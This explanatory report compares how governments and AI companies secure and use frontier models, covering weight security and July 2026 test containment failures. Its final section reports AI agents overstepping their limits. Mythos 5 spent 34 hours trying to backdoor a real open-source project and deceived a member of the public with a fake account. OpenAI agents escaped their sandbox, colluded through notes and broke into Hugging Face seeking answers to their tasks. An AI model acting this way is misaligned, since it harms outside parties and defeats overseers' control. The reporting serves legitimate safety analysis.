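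The problems were much the same as Anthropic's. The models produced findings faster than people could check them, and badly planned scans wasted money on unimportant code or sent busy security teams many doubtful results. Confirmed flaws then waited in a queue for repair.

The centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how a team used it. AISI's research had found that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code if the software around them was well designed. This fits Epoch AI's doubts about whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. A government department without access to the newest model can therefore still do useful work with a slightly older one.

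The trial is decent evidence that civil servants, with some specialist help, can use company models well. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the models were finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). The next phase will include more departments and private code, which officials can't hand to a company as easily.

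### How American agencies got access

American agencies had a less orderly start. IFP found that CISA, short of staff after the previous year's cuts, still had no access to Mythos weeks after the April announcement. Meanwhile, military and intelligence agencies were trying to bring several companies' models onto their classified networks. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies for this purpose in late April or early May. The seven did not include Anthropic, which was still in dispute with the Pentagon.

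In May, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, set up a joint task force to work out how to run company models safely on the most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which draws on a Politico report. The immediate reason for creating the task force was the arrival of models such as Mythos that could find flaws faster than the best human hackers.

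The NSA was using Anthropic's models by June. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on 9 June. Two weeks later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency had lost access to the model. The Commerce Department also briefly put export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

The NSA could therefore lose a tool it wanted because another part of the government had quarrelled with the supplier. A company that uses only one AI developer runs a similar risk, but no one had declared Anthropic's partners a supply-chain threat. Under a national security directive from June, defence and intelligence agencies were to get the best models to their staff quickly and use several suppliers.

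On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that he was referring to talks with leading developers about the voluntary testing programme the president had ordered in June. Under the programme, a developer can give officials a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved, which models the NSA already used or whether it had received any unreleased ones. He said people would always check the models' output two or three times to make sure the agency was obeying the law.

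The NSA's "access" could mean logging in to a company's service like any other customer, running a copy of the model on its own machines, or using the model to attack its own classified networks as a test. Only the last two would help much with secret work, because an agency can't send secret code to an outside company's computers. If the NSA runs its own copy, it also has to protect the model's weights.

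The NSA wants to use the models to sift data as well as to hack. In September, its cyber security chief said AI would let analysts do "much faster" what now takes them days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

### What the agencies could add

Agencies have their most obvious advantage on classified networks. Anthropic's engineers know the model better than anybody at the NSA, but most of them can't enter the buildings that house these networks or read the code that runs on them. Finding flaws in that code requires staff who have clearances and understand the systems, which is why the joint task force exists.

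Agencies also know more about foreign hackers. A model can produce a list of a thousand flaws, and an intelligence agency may know which of them a foreign service is already using. Glasswing has had the most trouble deciding what to repair first, and this knowledge could help a great deal with that. No agency has said publicly that it advises Anthropic or the maintainers in this way about the flaws in the ledger.

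There is better evidence that agencies help decide who may use the models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the American government and others. In October Anthropic created a special level of access with very few safeguards for a small group of organisations that test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and it vets these applicants with the government. A company can check that an applicant is a registered business with a real security team, but it can't easily discover that the business is a front for a foreign intelligence service. In June the White House complained about a foreign user of Mythos over similar ties, which an intelligence agency is supposed to know about.

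The third advantage is that Cyber Command and the NSA can legally break into foreign computers, which would be a crime for an Anthropic employee. Mythos is better at exploiting flaws than at anything else in cybersecurity, so it may be worth more to these agencies than to the average software company. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI was becoming essential for attack as well as defence.

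Most information about how well the agencies use these models is secret. Anthropic's ledger is confusing, but a critic could use it to count the fixes and argue about them. There is no such record for the NSA, which may have found hundreds of flaws with company models or very few. The NSA may also keep some flaws for spying instead of reporting them, and a count of public reports would miss those, however skilful the work was.

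In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models in tests. The claim about skill is hard to reconcile with CAISI's record of testing unreleased models, but the NSA's advantage in staff is more plausible, since tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters compound.

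The same report describes a reversal of the historical roles of government and industry in cryptography. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did so. In early December the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption and published instructions. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that the newer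 standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

In the 1970s IBM discovered an attack on ciphers and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Here, too, companies made a discovery that stayed secret for months. The news "spooked" the NSA, in VandeHei's word, but it's unclear who was ahead. The agency's mathematicians may not have known of the weaknesses, or they may have known for years and been alarmed that companies had now found them too. Either way, the NSA could contribute something the companies couldn't, by judging what a foreign government might do with the result and telling the owners of sensitive networks what to replace first.

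## Protecting secrets from foreign spies: the record on both sides

China's spies might want the companies' work on encryption, but the models that produced it would be more valuable to them. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft.

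### RAND's five security levels

Companies and officials usually discuss this kind of protection in terms of a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report sorts attackers by their resources and rates a system by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the system should usually stop | Roughly what the attacker can spend |
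|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

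A billion dollars sounds like a lot to spend on a theft, but the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost roughly seven times as much.

A company can reach level 3 with very good commercial practice, which includes keeping the weights in a few places, giving few people access to them and paying outsiders to attack its defences. Level 5 requires defending against attackers who may recruit an engineer, tamper with equipment before delivery or use flaws that nobody else knows about. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Governments have spent decades using and resisting these methods, and they classify most of what they know about them.

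The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) shows how much of that knowledge is already in government rulebooks. It draws on the intelligence agencies' standards for rooms where people handle their most closely held secrets, an NSA specification for rooms that block radio signals, and a government memorandum on testing whether equipment leaks information through its electromagnetic emissions.

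One way to protect a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send out in about 13 minutes. If the hardware limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives defenders a chance to notice. The limit can't be zero because the model has to send answers to customers. An attacker who controls the machine could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers for hidden data. The aim is to increase the time needed to make a secret copy from minutes or hours to days or years, and so move a system from level 3 towards level 4.

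### What the companies say they can stop

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it can't stop. In August it published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) with an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not states that chain together unknown flaws or "sophisticated insiders". The post also reports that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can stop these attackers. Anthropic's February report defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's level 3 covers insider threats, so this exclusion alone may put Anthropic slightly below it.

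An outside assessment in December 2026 reached much the same result. The Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). OpenAI replied that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic agreed that stopping states would take more investment.

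Other developers may have weaker security than those two companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some have made no public commitments on security.

Anthropic lists ten main controls. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Staff log in with physical keys that a fake website can't copy, and users of the most powerful accounts have to log in again every hour. An attacker with a stolen login still can't reach sensitive systems from outside the approved networks. These are sensible measures, but outsiders can't judge how well they work, because Anthropic has withheld caveats about six of the ten.

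Model weights are hard to protect partly because many people need them to do their jobs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that many teams work on gathering data, training a model and refining it, so many people end up with access. In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though this was becoming less common.

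Competition also affects companies' security commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some of its commitments, including one based on RAND's security levels, make sense only if other companies match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic has taken further security measures since its August report. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, partly to improve security. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and is replacing other companies' software with its own, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). That many vulnerabilities means Anthropic had a lot to fix,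 but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

### Two government failures

OPM, the federal personnel office, holds the files of people who apply for security clearances, which list their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign friends. The House Oversight Committee's 2016 report, *The OPM Data Breach*, describes how hackers stole them. In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security told OPM that an intruder was in its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months and then removed it from the network. But a second intruder had got in three weeks earlier, using the login of a contractor that did background checks, and OPM didn't notice.

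The second intruder stayed for almost a year. In April 2015 OPM's security team spotted traffic to a web address that imitated one of the agency's own, and a tool from the security company Cylance identified the malicious software. By then the intruder had taken background records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. American officials blamed China. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy because China could compare the embassy's staff with the stolen records and look closely at anyone who wasn't in them.

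The Office of Personnel Management's inspector general had warned about weak security for years, and most users could log in with only a password. Anthropic's physical security keys would probably have stopped an intruder who had only a contractor's password. But this compares a personnel office in 2014 with a technology company in 2026, and the NSA would never have protected its own secrets with such weak security.

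The NSA lost secrets too. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. The most damaging was EternalBlue, released in April 2017, which exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had kept to itself. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised what it had lost. Microsoft published a fix a month before the release, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. In June Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack, which the White House later estimated had cost about $10 billion.

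Nobody has publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's hacking tools. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home a huge amount of classified material over two decades, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the group. The NSA built some of the best hacking tools in the world but couldn't keep them secret, which shows that an organisation can excel at attack and still be careless about its own staff and contractors.

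### A cloud provider and an AI company

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud service. They had a signing key, a secret number Microsoft uses to mark digital passes as genuine, which let them forge passes to accounts without knowing the passwords. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it long before the attack, but it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after the manual process caused an outage. A separate flaw let passes signed with the consumer key open business and government accounts as well.

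The State Department detected the hackers in June 2023, when an alert its security staff had written for unusual mailbox access went off. The alert relied on detailed logs that the department paid Microsoft extra for, so customers on cheaper plans could not have seen the same signs. The hackers had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

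The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board also found that other cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked, so its criticism applied more to Microsoft than to the whole industry. Afterwards Microsoft gave more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members.

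In this case the State Department was better than Microsoft at detecting hackers on Microsoft's own service. It needed only one well-designed alert, written by people who knew what normal use of their mailboxes looked like. But the department couldn't have repaired the flaw, and it couldn't have found the hackers without Microsoft's logs.

The AI companies have a much shorter record. The best-documented incident happened in April 2026, when Anthropic received an outside tip about some contractors at the firms that label its training data. They had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Access had been possible this way for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

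Anthropic cut off the contractors within 90 minutes of learning about them, and they did not take any weights or customer data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries mainly that someone might have used the access for distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Much like Microsoft, Anthropic had needed someone else to tell it about the problem.

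Shortly before it announced Mythos Preview that month, Anthropic had also suffered two leaks, neither of which exposed model weights. One revealed that Mythos existed, and the other exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #162*.

### Tools that a contractor made and sold

Private firms make some of the hacking tools that governments use, so the NSA's leaked tools may be weaker evidence of the state's own skill than they seem. Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, develops surveillance tools for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

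Peter Williams, an Australian and former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing the company's trade secrets. According to CyberScoop, he took at least eight exploits, or parts of them, that prosecutors said Trenchant meant only for the American government and its allies. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to supply buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. He received up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*.

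In 2026 a court sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. The US Treasury announced sanctions against the broker the same day, as Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reported.

Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s and then joined one of the two small firms that became Trenchant, according to Uren (2025). A skilled person can therefore learn the work in an agency and sell the results back to the same group of agencies from a private company. Outsiders can't tell how many of those agencies' tools come from such firms, so a successful state operation is only partial evidence of how skilled the state's own employees are.

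The case also shows the limits of trust. Williams had an intelligence background and ran the company, so a firm seeking a reliable person to guard its secrets might well have hired him.

### Why breach counts mislead

Governments have lost millions of personnel files and an arsenal of hacking tools, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. Comparing these records directly is unfair to governments, which have held valuable secrets for much longer, in far more places, and against more determined enemies. Leading AI companies have had something worth a major intelligence operation for only a few years.

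"The government" is also too broad a category. OPM's breached systems were unclassified and a personnel office ran them, so the breach is weak evidence of how well the NSA protects its most secret networks. Microsoft's failure in 2023 is likewise weak evidence about OpenAI's security.

Contractors complicate the count further, because a large, careful organisation can still lose secrets through a smaller one that it pays. OPM's intruder used a contractor's login, Martin worked for a contractor, and outside data labellers got into Anthropic's models.

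The biggest problem in comparing the two records is that they leave out undetected thefts. The public knows about the NSA's lost tools because the thieves published them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of these tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably copied them from an NSA attack rather than broken into the agency, which would mean that the NSA exposed the tools by using them.

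AI companies take a similar risk every time a model answers a question, because a foreign developer can collect the answers and use them to train its own model. According to rud.is, Anthropic treats this as a serious attack if someone collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them noticeably improves another model at risky tasks such as hacking. A state may therefore get part of what it wants without stealing the weights, but Anthropic points out that theft becomes more attractive as companies make such copying harder.

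The companies probably would not notice a careful theft. Rud.is describes how a member of Anthropic's staff, whose use of AI the company wasn't logging, set AI agents to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One agent deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and a spy would not have deleted them.

The absence of known weight thefts is therefore weak evidence that the companies' security works. If only a few hundred people used a model, all in one isolated building, an intelligence agency would probably protect it better than any AI company, because agencies have much more practice protecting that kind of secret. But no agency has ever had to protect a secret that millions of outsiders use every day.

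### What agencies could lend the companies

In February 2026 Anthropic was already offering versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds to users with at least a Secret clearance. The most capable version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time. So a private company can run machines under the government's rules for secret material, but doing this for a new model that engineers are still changing is much harder.

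Rosen wants agencies to help by giving the companies classified assessments of the threat. An agency may know that a foreign service is approaching a particular engineer or has tampered with a supplier's equipment, and a company is unlikely to discover either by itself. The former intelligence officers AI companies have hired know how such operations work, but they no longer see new intelligence. The companies would need enough staff with clearances to receive the warnings and act on them.

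The government could also vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can, by checking names against intelligence files. This would be slow and could exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers. It would also create a list of the people with access to the most valuable models, with details of their debts and family problems. After the OPM breach, engineers might reasonably hesitate to give the government this information.

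The most useful help the government could lend a company would probably be a team of hackers with permission to try to steal its model weights. A commercial testing firm can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but only an agency such as the NSA can imitate a hostile state with secret exploits and years to prepare. A company can't really know whether it has reached level 4 or 5 until such a team has tried to break in. But the test would show the company's weaknesses to an agency whose work includes collecting them. The NSA wanted DES to have a short key, which is a good reason to want written limits on what the agency may keep.

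Anne Neuberger, who worked at the NSA and later became deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and concluded that a working system needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks and a means of enforcement. Nevo, RAND's lead author on securing model weights, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Better coordination could bring some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

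### What strict secrecy would cost

Rosen says the companies need, among other things, to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures slow research. An engineer on an isolated network can't download a new software library in a minute, and a colleague may have to approve each experiment that touches the weights. A company that adopted the measures alone would fall behind its rivals, which is a good argument for requiring them of every company.

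Outside scrutiny would also become harder. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, and Amodei has proposed placing them inside the companies with the same access as employees. Each evaluator is one more person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Keeping them out for that reason would be a mistake, because even a company that guards its models perfectly can be wrong about what they do.

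Ideas about how to train a model are much harder to protect than the model's weights. Weights are files, so a company can lock them in a few data centres while its researchers send questions to the model from outside. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that training ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. It identifies 44 ways to steal them. To block most of these, a company would have to stop its researchers from discussing their work with one another, which is how they come up with many of their ideas.

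Even isolating researchers might not keep their ideas secret. The Manhattan Project kept its scientists behind fences at Los Alamos and censored their letters, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Protecting the model weights first seems better, because a thief who has them needs only enough chips to run the model, rather than the chips and engineers needed to train one from stolen ideas.

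## Two AI containment failures in July 2026

A test environment has to keep the model inside, which is a different security problem from protecting model weights against theft. In July 2026, about two weeks apart, a British government institute and an American company each failed to contain models they were testing. In both cases the models were working as agents, without a person approving each step, and they attacked people or organizations that had nothing to do with the test.

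### The AISI test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of seven models, in 122 runs, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. Both choices were normal for its cyber tests. The agents never broke out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and they didn't need to do so to reach the internet.

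Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside their task, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these counts to compare the two models, since AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions. Most of the actions also came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

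That agent found an open-source project online and wrongly concluded that it was connected to the test. It spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no real-world harm. However, one outsider tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report described by the programmer Willison (2026).

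AISI admits several mistakes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and didn't reconsider soon enough. It monitored general traffic rather than the test itself. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the task to solve it. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave third parties alone. Willison was most surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access.

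### The October studies of Mythos 5

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the model's behaviour. AISI (2026) treats the incident as two failures: the test environment should have prevented harm however the model behaved, and the model should have stayed within the limits of its task.

To study the second failure, AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and let it continue. In some replays, the researchers changed the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often in these replays. When the researchers separately asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, its answer was often yes.

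AISI found that Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated and never made the opposite error. This suggests more than an honest mistake, since honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way and should become less common as the evidence against them gets stronger. AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models, according to The Indian Express.

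Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the runs in which Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays measure how likely the model is to take the last step once it is close to an attack, not how likely it is to attack somebody in an ordinary test. In the original test, it went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs (21%), and most of those nine involved nothing as serious as the attack.

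Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This claim is hard to check, and the company has missed similar behaviour before.

### The OpenAI test

OpenAI was also measuring how well its models could hack. According to its technical report, it was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, though GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. As at AISI, the usual filters were off.

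Unlike AISI, OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet. The agents could install software only through an internal server. They found flaws in that server that its maker hadn't known about and used them to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might host the answers to their tasks.

The report gives this chronology:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
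| May | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another on the internal server, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices both. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The server fails. Staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it, and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
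| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
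| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The harm was much greater than in the British case. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also used four accounts on other companies' services, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's customers were not affected.

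### Similar mistakes

Switching off the filters is normal when testing a model's maximum ability. But it made the other protections more important, and both organisations were relying on protections they had designed for weaker models.

Both also gave agents tasks that the agents couldn't solve as intended. The ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. AISI's faulty instructions had a similar effect in some runs, although the agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Checking that a task has a solution takes little work compared with investigating a break-in.

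Clearer instructions might have helped too. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This doesn't contradict AISI's replays, because AISI told Mythos 5 a fact about its target, whereas OpenAI's product instructions tell a model to stay within bounds. The models and tasks also differed.

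AISI made the more basic engineering mistake. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and similar controls here would probably have blocked the whole attack. OpenAI had built a barrier, which failed partly because of flaws that nobody could have been expected to know about. Its later failure was more one of management than of technical skill. OpenAI had three warnings in about six weeks and carried on, and in early July the people responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were working together, even though another team had seen signs of it in May.

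AISI also had a warning. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, the same day AISI published its findings about cheating in its cyber tests. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. AISI may have prepared the runs earlier, but four days was enough time to ask whether the runs still needed open internet access.

### Who noticed, and how soon

AISI detected the problem within about three days of the first unauthorised action. The alert that made OpenAI stop its tests came 11 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. It was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and responders needed another day to find the connection to Hugging Face. AISI took one hour to finish stopping its tests. OpenAI began to stop its tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime the agents had read 956 of its stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

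The government institute did better on these times, but probably more because of its size than its public status. AISI had 122 runs to check and could review them all within days, while OpenAI later searched millions of records from training and testing. AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, which security teams commonly watch for. An agent whose activity was harder to notice might have continued for longer.

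Outsiders did some of the most important work in both cases. In the British case, a member of the public recognised the malicious code, probably before AISI knew about it, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. Hugging Face, a private company much smaller than OpenAI, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Both the slowest responder and one of the most capable were companies.

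### Candour

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after it discovered the problem, along with a technical report that the law firm Pinsent Masons summarised. AISI had already told GitHub, which hosted the project, and it named its own errors at once. It was less convincing when it described the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", in a "controlled evaluation", because it hadn't designed the test to look for this behaviour and didn't control what the agents did on the internet.

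OpenAI was nominally faster, since it told the public a day after it found the link. But Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Its first statement called the test environment "highly isolated" and didn't mention the warnings from May, June and early July. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026). A week after the disclosure, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still contrasted Hugging Face's openness with OpenAI's.

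The technical report OpenAI eventually published is much better. It contains nearly all the damaging facts above, including the June decision to let the run continue, and it gives a timeline of OpenAI's own failures to the minute, which few organisations publish. OpenAI also had more to lose than AISI by speaking early, because its agents had broken into another company and it might face legal claims.

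A third case makes it harder to attribute candour to whether an organisation is public or private. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. No victim had forced it to disclose them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

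### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, so for about two months the British government had less new evidence about the most dangerous hacking abilities while models were improving quickly. By 1 October, AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and changed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its testing. AISI has also searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

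OpenAI shut down the research model, restricted network access and began to monitor agents' written reasoning during training and testing. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff would still have had to act on the alert, and in June nobody stopped the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

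The first repairs weren't enough, and on 20 September a model in training reached the web from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped its main training work for almost two weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that it restarted on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in almost every remaining service connecting the training environment to the outside. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that these attacks used hundreds of billions of tokens and that OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including Linux. AISI would struggle to pay for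 testing on that scale, but it could call on the NCSC's specialists instead.

### Why the two cases can't settle a ranking

Directly comparing AISI's and Anthropic's incident rates would be misleading. AISI had incidents in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, while Anthropic's first search found three in 141,006, or one in 47,000. But AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and most of its incidents involved an especially capable model. Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into a real system. None of AISI's agents is known to have done that, except for reaching one outsider's isolated test environment. OpenAI has published no comparable rate.

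The two organisations were not fully separate either, since AISI was testing company models with filters that the companies had agreed to switch off. Private testers made similar mistakes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had accidentally connected the models to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website during a test by the security firm Irregular, because the website had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise.

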